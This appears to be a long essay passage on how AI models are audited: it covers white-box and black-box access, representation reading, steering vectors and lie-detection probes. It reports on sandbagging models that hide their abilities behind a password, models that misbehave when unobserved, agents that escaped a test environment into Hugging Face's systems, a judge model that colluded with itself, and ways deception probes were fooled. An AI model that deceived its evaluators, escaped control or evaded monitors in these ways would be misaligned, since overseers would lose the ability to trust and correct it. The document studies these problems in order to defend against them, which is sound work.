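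Comparisons with black-box methods have also been mixed. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent tried to identify behaviors that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Tools that use activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models, but on others they made little difference, and the best black-box tools beat them. *Pando* (2026) reports that prompting does at least as well as any white-box method when a model explains itself faithfully, but that some gradient-based methods help when the explanations are missing or false. These results weaken the assumption that a white-box audit has found more than a black-box one, but they aren't a reason to refuse an auditor the weights, since an auditor who has them can still send prompts.

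The label "white-box" covers both methods that explain a model's internals and methods that only use them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) defines white-box methods as those that assume full access to a model's internals. One of its methods breaks activations down into features that a person may be able to interpret. Another adds random noise to the activations in the hope that the model will reveal its secret.

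### Apollo Research's version

Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior. In April 2024, Apollo published a short summary, also called *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The summary describes white-box techniques as methods that involve "looking inside the model and understanding why" it made its decisions. Its basic argument for white-box evaluation is that good behavior is more reassuring when evaluators also know that the model has good reasons for it.

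This is a good argument for the understanding sense, but the paper defines white-box as full access. Suppose an auditor downloads a model and uses gradients to find a string that disables its safeguards. Casper and colleagues would call this white-box because she had the whole model. She meets only half of Apollo's description, because she looked inside the model but can't say why the string works. The summary is also inconsistent, because it lists adversarial attacks, including attacks on activations, as a case where white-box evaluations are more efficient, and these attacks need no understanding.

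The division of labor may explain some of the difference. According to the paper's list of contributions, the Apollo authors worked mainly on the limits of black-box access, interpretability, the discussion and two appendices, while others worked on the definitions and the attacks. Apollo also says that evaluations based on interpretability are a core part of its vision, so it makes sense that its summary stresses them.

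Under the paper's definition, anyone with a suitable computer could carry out a white-box evaluation of Llama 2 in 2024, because its weights were public. If a white-box evaluation has to explain why a model behaves as it does, nobody could then do more than a partial one on a leading model, as the paper's appendix makes clear. A policymaker who read only the summary could reasonably think that auditors who were given the weights would also be able to explain the model's behavior.

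### Should audit reports disclose both access and methods?

Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know both what access auditors had and what methods they used. Suppose a report says that auditors had full access to a model and found no deception. If they only chatted with it, the finding is no stronger than one from a black-box audit. If the report instead describes the chats in detail but doesn't say what access the auditors had, readers can't tell whether the auditors thought chatting was the best test or the company refused to allow anything else.

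Even a full account of the methods may leave the auditors' access unclear. Training a probe requires activations, but the company may have run the probe itself and sent the auditors only the scores. The auditors would then have to trust the company's work.

In 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. Someone who knew only that independent experts had investigated on site would probably assume they had much more freedom.

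Most evaluation reports from the years around the paper's publication don't meet its standard. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) examined 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, and only seven described the evaluators' access or other resources. The average score for this item was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.15 for describing how the evaluation worked. Only two of the 21 governance frameworks examined in the study called for this information.

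Some evaluators have since disclosed more about their work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, discloses its methods, which versions of a model it could use and for how long, and says in its public reports if the access wasn't sufficient. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to disclose their methods, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest, but its minimum list doesn't explicitly mention how much of the model the evaluator could access.

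The value of access depends on the question, so knowing an audit's access and methods is still not enough to judge its result. Goyal and colleagues tested this on small classifiers as well as language models. In one task, auditors estimated how much a classifier's average prediction differed between two groups of people. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was large enough. This is expected, because the difference depends only on outputs and the main problem is averaging enough of them. In another task, auditors tried to detect when a developer had swapped in the classifier's answer to a different input. Those who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. A report on fairness should therefore give the number of queries at least as prominently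 as the level of access, and a report on tampering with answers must include what the auditors saw besides the answers.

Disclosing access and methods also doesn't show whether the auditors understood the model. Auditors might report that they had all the weights, trained a lie-detection probe on a middle layer and got an AUROC of 0.99. Readers would know how the auditors got the number, but not what the probe had detected or whether it would work on a different kind of lie.

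## How representation reading and steering vectors work

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is lying can look for a single direction in the model's activations that separates honest answers from dishonest ones. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named this approach and gave a standard method for it. The method first finds a direction for a concept such as honesty. Using that direction to measure the concept while the model runs is called representation reading. Evaluators can also add the direction to the activations to change the model's behavior, in which case it is called a steering vector.

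### Top-down and bottom-up research

Zou and colleagues take a top-down approach, starting with a concept that people care about and looking for a pattern of activity across a whole layer that tracks it, without asking how individual neurons produce it. They call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up. In that research, people identify neurons or features, trace the connections between them, and try to assemble a circuit that performs some task, such as getting from "Dallas" to "Austin" by way of "Texas".

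"Representation Engineering" takes its contrast between circuits and representations from neuroscience, where one school explains thinking by the connections between neurons and another by the activity of large populations of neurons. The paper argues that the second approach is more useful for complex phenomena, much as psychologists don't try to derive everything from neurotransmitters. It adds that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work. It also notes that some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers, which it considers incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The last argument is weaker than the others, since a network with backup circuits might also survive the loss of a layer.

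Zou and colleagues want both bottom-up and top-down research to continue. They associate the bottom-up approach with mechanistic explanations and the top-down approach with functional ones. For example, "this direction tracks honesty" is a functional explanation, which could be true and useful even if nobody knew how the model computed anything.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure honesty. She puts each of some simple statements into two prompts, identical except that one tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest. She runs both prompts and records the activations of one chosen layer at the same token each time. For a concept like usefulness, Zou and colleagues instead give the model texts that contain different amounts of the concept, ask it to consider the amount, and record the activations just before it would answer.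 They typically need 5 to 128 examples.

Call the activations for pair *i* hᵢ⁺ (honest) and hᵢ⁻ (dishonest). The evaluator subtracts one from the other, averages the differences over all *n* pairs, and divides the result by its length to get a direction *v* of length 1:

m = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), v = m / ‖m‖

The score of any new activation *h* is its dot product with *v*:

s(h) = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

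A layer of a real model has thousands of activations per token, but two are enough to show the procedure:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (0, 1) | (5, 3) |
| 2 | (6, 7) | (2, 3) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | (5, 8) | (1, 6) | (4, 2) |

The average difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.8, 0.6). The honest activations average (5, 6), which scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. The dishonest ones average (1, 3), which scores 2.6. The evaluator could set her threshold halfway between, at 5.1. A new answer with activations of (2, 2) would score 2.8, so she would classify it as dishonest.

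Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA) instead of the average. The first principal component is the direction in which a set of points varies most. PCA measures variation around the average, so it would normally remove what the differences have in common. To avoid this, they reversed the sign of every other difference. In the example this gives (5, 3), (−4, −4), (3, 3) and (−4, −2), which average to zero. The first principal component is again (0.8, 0.6), and it accounts for 98% of the variation. But (−0.8, −0.6) describes the same line equally well, so the evaluator still needs a few labeled examples to tell which direction means "honest".

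She could also train a probe, for example with logistic regression, which adjusts the direction to classify the labeled examples as well as possible. She would again score new activations with a dot product.

### Steering with the same direction

To steer the model, the evaluator adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 5, the activations (2, 2) become (6, 5) and their score rises from 2.8 to 7.8. The later layers then compute from the new activations. A negative α lowers the score. She can also remove the direction by subtracting (v · h)v, which turns (2, 2) into (−0.24, 0.32) and brings the score to zero.

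The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect one direction to work for both reading and steering. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the idea that networks encode high-level concepts as directions, or nearly so. Early support came from lists of numbers that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". If later layers detect honesty by something like a dot product with *v*, then adding *v* should make the model act as though the text contained more honesty. Bartoszcze and colleagues think the evidence that some concepts are linear is much stronger than the evidence that all concepts are. For example, one network trained on a board game encoded the state of the board nonlinearly.

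To check whether steering worked, the evaluator has to look at what the model does rather than at the score. Because *v* has length 1, adding αv always raises the score at the steered layer by exactly α, even if the change has no effect on the rest of the model.

These methods need little access to the model. To find *v* and score new inputs, an evaluator has to choose the inputs and observe the activations of one layer. To steer, she also has to change those activations. She doesn't need the model's gradients or a copy of its weights, so a company could provide enough access through an online service that returns activations and accepts a vector to add to them. Training a logistic regression probe does use gradients, but only those of the probe.

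One stronger variant, Zou and colleagues' "contrast vectors", computes a new vector for every input by running it with both an honest and a dishonest instruction, which takes over three times as much computing. Another of their stronger variants trains small extra weight matrices to produce the desired activations, which requires gradients through the model.

### The 2023 honesty experiments

For their main example, Zou and colleagues used true statements and told models to be honest or dishonest about them. The resulting direction distinguished the two conditions with over 90% accuracy on statements not used to find it. They then tested it in situations where nobody told the model to lie. They asked a model what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, and it said it would admit to it. When they asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, it said it would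 claim self-defense. The activations pointed clearly more toward dishonesty in the second case. But the two cases also differ in topic, so the direction might reflect violence or crime as well as dishonesty.

Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by adding up the scores from the middle 20 layers. It responded to deliberate falsehoods, but also when a model openly discussed a lie without telling one, writing that a made-up grade was not "too high that it would raise suspicion". They acknowledged that this complicates lie detection. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs.

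The largest test used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The usual scoring method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3% accuracy by this method. When the researchers instead took the answer with the highest truthfulness score, the average rose to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples they had used to find the direction. They concluded that the models often knew the truth and were being dishonest.

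I would be more cautious than this, because the result mainly shows that the activations contain information about which answer is right.

 

Asking the models to describe each answer's truthfulness in words got 47.2%, so ordinary questioning can produce more than half of the improvement.

Steering helped less than reading. Adding the basic honesty direction raised accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points came from contrast vectors, which raised the larger model's accuracy to 54.0%.

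### AxBench and newer comparisons

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, another language model wrote passages that contained it. Each method got 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some of which used a related word in a different sense to make detection harder.

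For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings *a*, *b* and *c*:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing the concept into a reply that ignores the question. The averages for some of the methods were:

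| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| PCA on differences, after Zou and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference was more than twice as good at steering. Neither steered nearly as well as simply asking the model for the concept in a prompt. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features without using labels, did poorly at both tasks. PCA's low score doesn't quite test Zou and colleagues' recipe, because Wu and colleagues paired examples at random instead of matching prompts that differed only in the concept.

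The word-counting classifier did not use the model at all, yet it scored only 0.028 below the best method. A high AUROC on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a reading has found anything in the activations beyond what was obvious from the text.

Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and beat prompting on one layer of each Gemma model, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained "shift adapter" scored 0.867 on the 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, close to the 0.914 of ordinary fine-tuning with small added matrices. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can also beat simple baselines, and chooses the steering strength separately for each feature.

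AxBench took its concepts from lists of sparse autoencoder features. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes these concepts as often too fine-grained, and Wu and colleagues themselves say that the labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract ideas. The rankings might differ for a concept like honesty.

### Why the best direction for reading may not steer

Zou and colleagues had already noticed a difference between reading and steering in 2023. When they looked for a direction that tracks how pleasant a situation is, logistic regression gave the most accurate readings, but adding the direction it found had little or no effect on what the model wrote.

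The two-number example shows how this can happen. The first number is between 0 and 2 for dishonest answers and between 4 and 6 for honest ones, so it separates them cleanly. The second number varies more and overlaps. A classifier should therefore rely on the first number. Statisticians make this adjustment with the Fisher discriminant, where Σ measures how the activations vary within each group:

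w ∝ Σ⁻¹m

In the example, *w* is about (1.00, −0.05). Suppose the model gives a dishonest answer on an unusual topic, with activations of (1, 9). The answer scores 6.2 along the mean-difference direction *v*, above the threshold of 5.1, so the evaluator would wrongly call it honest. Along *w* it scores about 0.6, well below the halfway point of 2.8. But if the rest of the model responds to both activations in the proportions of *v*, a push along *w* has only 77% of the effect of an equally long push along *v*.

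In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a series of directions between these two extremes on three open models. They compared steering effects at a fixed amount of disruption to unrelated text, so that a direction couldn't score higher just by disturbing the model more. The best reading directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, but directions between the two steered better. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best reading direction was in 59 of 60 cases.

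Adding a direction that detects a concept can make the model express that concept less. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found this in attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding it made the model choose such answers less often. Adding a direction always raises the detection score in the head where it is added, but in these cases later heads responded as if the concept were absent.

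Torop and colleagues found such inverted directions for all five concepts they tested in all three models. Because they were searching for these directions, the result doesn't show how common they are. Using the response of later heads to decide which directions to reverse improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering tends to work better when the two groups are further apart along the mean difference. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the inverted directions show that good separation doesn't guarantee that steering will work as intended.

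### Three claims a reading might support

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's honesty score dropped while it answered a question. Readers might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs a different experiment to support it: that honesty can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses the decoded information, or that someone knows how the model computes it.

To show that a concept can be decoded, an evaluator has to score examples that weren't used to find the direction, preferably including new kinds of examples. She should also compare the result with a classifier that sees only the text. If the reading fails, the concept may still be there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes layers where a concept is absent from layers where the mean difference fails because the concept is encoded nonlinearly.

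To show that the model uses the direction, an evaluator has to change the model's activations along it and see whether the behavior changes. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) lists this ability to check a reading by steering as one of the method's advantages. The evaluator also needs a comparison, because almost any strong push will change something. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "I don't know" on factual questions. Among questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points.

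Adding a direction to a model's activations can show that it influences the model, but not that the model normally depends on it. To test that, a researcher has to remove the direction and see whether performance drops. Zou and colleagues tried this with a direction they got by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The direction worked well for reading pleasantness and for steering, but removing it made no noticeable difference, presumably because the model had other ways to get the same information. Zou and colleagues also propose a stricter test, in which the researcher removes everything related to the concept, puts back only the direction, and checks whether the ability returns.

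To show how a model computes something, an evaluator has to trace the parts that do it, which requires mechanistic interpretability. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did part of this for a direction that controls whether models refuse requests. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the steering effect. Then they steered the model while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. In three open models, 8–11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Steering vectors found by different methods worked through largely the same connections, even though the vectors weren't very similar.

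This is progress toward an explanation, but Cheng and colleagues traced only the layers from the steering point onward. Their circuit explains how an added vector leads to a refusal, but not how the model gets from a prompt to that vector. An evaluator who wanted to explain a reading would need to understand that earlier step too. The tracing also used gradients and activations from throughout the model, so it requires much more access than the reading did.

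### Labeled examples and new kinds of input

Zou and colleagues call their PCA method unsupervised because it doesn't use labels to find the direction. But someone still has to write the contrasting instructions, which serve much the same purpose as labels. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. The examples in a small set may also happen to share some superficial feature. Zou and colleagues saw a small fraction of their runs do much worse than average for this reason.

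A direction derived from many examples can also track the wrong thing. Goyal and colleagues, for example, suspected that their probes had learned traces of an instruction to deceive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for problems like this. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions both as a normal assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction, so that the instruction no longer revealed which answers were false.

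To find out why, the researchers built tests in which the truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one, they asked the model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right ones. A probe that had actually learned to detect instruction-following would score "[11]" higher. In another test, the false answer was the more probable one, and in the third, it was the one a fictional character believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

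von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple new probe on elementary facts, including correct answers that broke an instruction, and it passed all three. So better examples can fix a known confusion. But evaluators can only correct for confusions they have thought of, and a probe that passes these tests may still have learned some other feature that happened to accompany truth in its training data.

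Natarajan and colleagues doubt that one probe can detect every kind of deception. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after the fact would have improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them and train probes for those. This is sensible for monitoring a known risk, but an evaluator looking for deception in a new model may not know which kind to expect.

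## How published classifications place representation reading

Representation reading uses some of a model's activations as input, but it doesn't explain how the model computes anything. Whether it counts as white-box therefore depends on whether the criterion is access to the model's internals or understanding of them. Several published classifications of AI evaluations switch criteria partway through, so representation reading can change category within the same classification.

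### Two definitions from one project

In early 2024, a project called "Evaluating Alignment Evaluations" at AI Safety Camp, a research program, posted a taxonomy that describes evaluations along 24 dimensions. The tenth dimension is which information about the model an evaluation uses, but its categories describe what the evaluator has access to. They range from "no box", where the evaluator predicts how the model will behave from a description of it, to white-box, which means full access to the internals.

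The taxonomy covers only evaluations of AI systems, so it leaves out Hubinger's understanding-based evaluations, which assess developers. An evaluation can therefore be white-box in this taxonomy without explaining anything about the model.

The other post, *Thinking about propensity evaluations* (Riché, Raldua Veuthey and Gietz, 2024), is about evaluations of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. It first defines white-box as access to a model's outputs and internal states. It later defines white-box methods as those that "take as inputs some or all of the models' internals", and its first example is representation engineering.

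Suppose a company sends an evaluator the activations of one layer, and she scores them for honesty. Her evaluation would not be white-box under the taxonomy, because she doesn't have full access, but it would be under the second definition in the propensity post, which requires only "some" of the internals.

Riché and colleagues point out that developers often measure honesty by checking whether a model's answers are true, but a model that doesn't know the answer can be honest and still be wrong. They suggest using probes of the model's internals to filter out the questions it can't answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a probe indicates that it knew the answers to 10 of the other 30. The model was truthful on 70% of the questions, but honest on 70 of the 80 it knew, or 87.5%. If the probe was wrong about five of those 10, the honesty score should have been 70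 out of 75, or about 93%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the probe is wrong, but she doesn't have to understand how the model stores its knowledge.

In the post, Riché and colleagues also hope for evaluations that go beyond detection and could show a model "doing the right thing, for the right reason". Apollo Research expressed a similar hope in its summary of the audit paper, but Riché and colleagues hope to get there with a different set of tools, called causal abstraction. A researcher using these tools writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the model's answers, then tests whether parts of the network play the same roles as the algorithm's steps.

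One study they cite trained a network on a puzzle with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. Suppose the network sees (A, A) and (B, B) and answers "yes". The researcher takes the part of the activations that seems to record whether the left pair matches, and replaces it with the same part from a run on (A, C) and (B, B). If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the answer should change to "no". The relevant part may be spread over many neurons, so the method trains a rotation of the activations to find it. According to the post, the researchers found an algorithm that matched the network perfectly.

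A match like this explains why the network gives its answers, at least on the puzzle, but an honesty direction found from contrasting prompts doesn't explain a model's answers. Listing both methods as "white-box" could easily lead readers to think that representation reading also reveals a model's reasons. The post does warn that current methods usually miss some of a model's representations of a concept, and that this can create "interpretability illusions".

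The change of definition may be an oversight, since the project released both posts as unfinished work and its members weren't especially satisfied with the quality. But more polished publications have similar problems.

### The polygraph comparison

Riché and colleagues also classify how people evaluate each other, for example before giving someone a security clearance. They class criminal records and letters of recommendation as no-box evidence, interviews as black-box, and polygraphs and "brain fingerprints" as gray-box. A polygraph measures signs such as sweating, while a brain fingerprint uses electrical activity in the brain to judge whether someone recognizes an image they shouldn't. These measurements may correlate with what a person is thinking, but they don't explain the thinking, and an examiner can use a polygraph without any theory of how people make up lies.

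An evaluator can use an honesty direction in the same way. But an honest model's activations may move in the "dishonest" direction for an unrelated reason, just as an honest person may sweat because the test makes them nervous.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, showed how someone could exploit this. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The first team had seen deception probes raise false alarms at double negatives, so it trained one of the harmless models to overuse them, and the probes raised false alarms again. The probes also correctly pointed to one of the two models hiding abilities, but the second team found the scores hard to interpret and check, and didn't rely on them much.

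Riché and colleagues call the polygraph gray-box and representation engineering white-box. The two methods differ mainly in what an evaluator can observe and change. Activations are part of the computation that produces a model's answer, while sweat is a side effect of brain activity. An evaluator can also rerun the same model with one word of the prompt changed, or alter an activation and see what happens. However, both methods measure something internal that may go along with lying, and neither explains the lie. A definition that counts a method as white-box because it uses "some" internals would therefore include the polygraph.

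Riché and colleagues suggest that because people already use polygraphs, they may find similar tests of AI easier to understand and accept. This is plausible, but the writers also describe the science behind polygraphs as underdeveloped, so familiarity would be a poor reason to trust an AI lie detector.

### Do internal techniques show how a model works?

The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook, mostly avoids terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" in its chapter on evaluations. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the version of the chapter published as a literature review, divides techniques into behavioral ones, which examine what a model does, and internal ones, which examine how it does it. The internal group includes mechanistic interpretability, representation engineering and probes.

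But when Grey and Segerie describe probes individually, they say that probes detect specific worrying behaviors and aren't meant to explain the model's complete mechanisms. Their example is a "coup probe", which researchers trained on written examples of ways an AI might try to take over. It reliably flagged such plans, including reworded and translated versions. This could make it a useful alarm, but it doesn't show how a model comes up with a plan.

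A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, so an accurate probe may not reveal even part of the model's mechanism. It would be more accurate to say that internal techniques examine what happens inside a model, and that some of them explain how it works.

Grey and Segerie class fine-tuning as behavioral, even though it changes the model's weights. *Evaluation Techniques*, the online version of their textbook published by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), does the same but later includes a form of fine-tuning in its discussion of internal techniques. Its example comes from Poser, a benchmark of 324 pairs of language models. One model in each pair always behaves well, and the other misbehaves when it believes nobody will catch it. Testers have to identify the misbehaving model using only prompts to which both give identical outputs, so they can't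 tell the models apart by their answers. Fine-tuning both models to misbehave and comparing how fast they learned identified the right one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Poser also shows that a method can work well without explaining much. The most successful strategy added random noise to the activations and checked which model shifted more toward bad behavior. It caught 98% of the deceptive models, even though the noise has no meaning. Another strategy, a form of representation reading, looked for suspicious concepts such as "security" or "harmful behavior" along directions in the activations. It provided labels that people can understand but was right only 71% of the time.

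Other papers have since repeated the claim that white-box methods show how a model works. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) introduce a test of whether AI agents that manage computers take more power than their tasks require. Citing Grey and Segerie, they write that white-box methods look inside a model to "decipher how a response is generated". They later treat white-box methods as another name for linear probes, which they call "essentially a lie detector tool". A lie detector doesn't decipher how a response is generated, so the two descriptions fit different methods. In a fireside chat called *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said he sometimes calls his practical style of interpretability "model internals" to avoid debates over definitions.

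### Six methods compared

The table below separates the three criteria for six common methods. Circuit analysis is the bottom-up tracing done in mechanistic interpretability.

| Method | Access needed | Does it use internals? | Understanding gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation reading | Activations of at least one layer | Yes, to produce the score | Little: a concept can be decoded |
| Steering | Ability to read and change activations | Yes, to change the model's behavior | Some: a direction can affect the output |
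| Gradient-based attack | Gradients of the target or of a similar model | Yes, to find an input | Little: a failure exists |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a service that trains the model | Yes, to change the weights | Little: what the model does after training |
| Circuit analysis | Activations throughout the model, the ability to change them, and often gradients | Yes, to trace the computation | A partial explanation of the outputs studied |
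| Reading the chain of thought | The text | No | A possible reason, which needs testing |

The table's access column is the easiest to dispute. For representation reading, it lists the activations the evaluator needs instead of a label such as "gray-box" or "white-box", because papers define those labels differently. Casper and colleagues classify activations from a single layer as gray-box information. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of ways to measure a language model's uncertainty, has no gray-box category and counts even output probabilities as white-box. By that definition, an evaluator who saw only that "Austin" had a probability of 86.7% would be doing white-box work. A method's name is also an unreliable guide to the access it needs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) cites Casper and colleagues' definition of white-box as full access, but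 steering requires much less.

Fine-tuning is harder to place. Casper and colleagues' table excludes it from gray-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes it. Including it makes more sense for online fine-tuning services like OpenAI's. An evaluator who wants to choose the training method needs more control than these services offer, and may need the weights.

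An attacker can sometimes carry out a gradient-based attack without white-box access to the target by using an open model's gradients, as with the strings that also worked on GPT-4. Casper and colleagues therefore list such transferred attacks as possible with queries alone. Transfer is unreliable, though, so a failed transferred attack is weaker evidence of a model's robustness than a failed attack that used the model's own gradients.

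The column on use is difficult because internals enter these methods at different stages. An evaluator who steers a model, attacks it with gradients or fine-tunes it uses internals to change the model or find an input, then judges the outputs as she would in a black-box test. Grey and Segerie, like Hubinger, can therefore reasonably call fine-tuning behavioral. The 2024 taxonomy handles this well by separating the ways to draw out a behavior, which include prompting, fine-tuning and steering, from the information the evaluator uses to judge it.

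Representation reading computes its score from a model's activations, so nobody can reproduce a low honesty score, for example, without those activations and the direction the evaluator used. By contrast, if an evaluator reports a string that makes a chatbot give dangerous advice, anyone who can use the same chatbot can try the string. Readers therefore have to trust the evaluator more with representation reading than with the other methods that use internals to test behavior.

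Representation reading may provide more than "little" understanding of a model. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) argues that a model needs some internal representation of the truth to keep up a complicated lie, so finding that representation would reveal something about how the model deceives. But the paper concedes that a probe can lose information or pick out the wrong representation, and may then fail on new kinds of input. An evaluator can't tell from the reading alone which representation the probe has found.

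The team also gives a reason to use a detector this simple. It trained a language model that judged dangerous responses accurately in nearly all cases but always approved its own help with biological weapons. A linear probe can't collude like this, because it has no goals. This is a good argument for using probes as monitors, but it depends on the probe being simple, not on anyone understanding the model it monitors.

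Steering gets "some" because, unlike reading, it tests whether a direction can affect the output.

Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that other methods miss, so it might seem to deserve more than "little". In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the searching team had the weights of all five models from the start, but the first phase banned training and gradients. The team classified only one model correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two models whose abilities were hidden. Cedar imitated a weaker model unless its prompt began with a password. For instance, when asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 without the password and 11, the right answer, with it.

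In the second phase, the team trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's performance rose sharply. The team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was hiding abilities rose from 25% to 96%. The result didn't show how Cedar recognized the password or suppressed its better answers. Training also improved the scores of some harmless models, so a rise in performance doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues put training-based methods in a separate category from black-box and white-box methods, which avoids having to decide whether training-based methods are internal.

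Circuit analysis gives a partial understanding of a model because each explanation covers only the inputs researchers studied. A good circuit can explain one answer in detail, and researchers can test it by changing the parts it identifies. But a model might work out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas, yet have memorized the answer to the same question about Houston from a quiz. Someone who traced only the first answer and assumed the model produced the second the same way would be wrong.

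Reading the chain of thought is the only method in the table that uses no internals, since the text is an output. Authors disagree about its category partly because companies don't always show the full text, so an evaluator may need special permission to read it, which is a form of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists it as a possible part of black-box access, while Azarm and colleagues mention it in the same list item as white-box methods.

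In Azarm and colleagues' own test, each agent has to write down its thoughts next to every command, and AI judges use these to tell a technical mistake from a deliberate attempt to gain power. Stated thoughts that aren't the agent's real reasons can mislead the judges, and Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of such reasoning is an open question.

An evaluator can check to some extent whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Suppose the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before answering "Austin". She could change "Texas" to "California" and let the model continue. If it now answers "Sacramento", the answer depends on the state named in the text. If it still answers "Austin", the written reasoning probably wasn't needed. Without seeing any activations, she would learn more about why the model gave its answer than she could from an honesty score.

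## Anthropic's 2025 auditing game with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, failed. The successful teams had some of the model's training data as well as white-box access, so white-box access alone may not explain their success.

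### Training a model to exploit its grader

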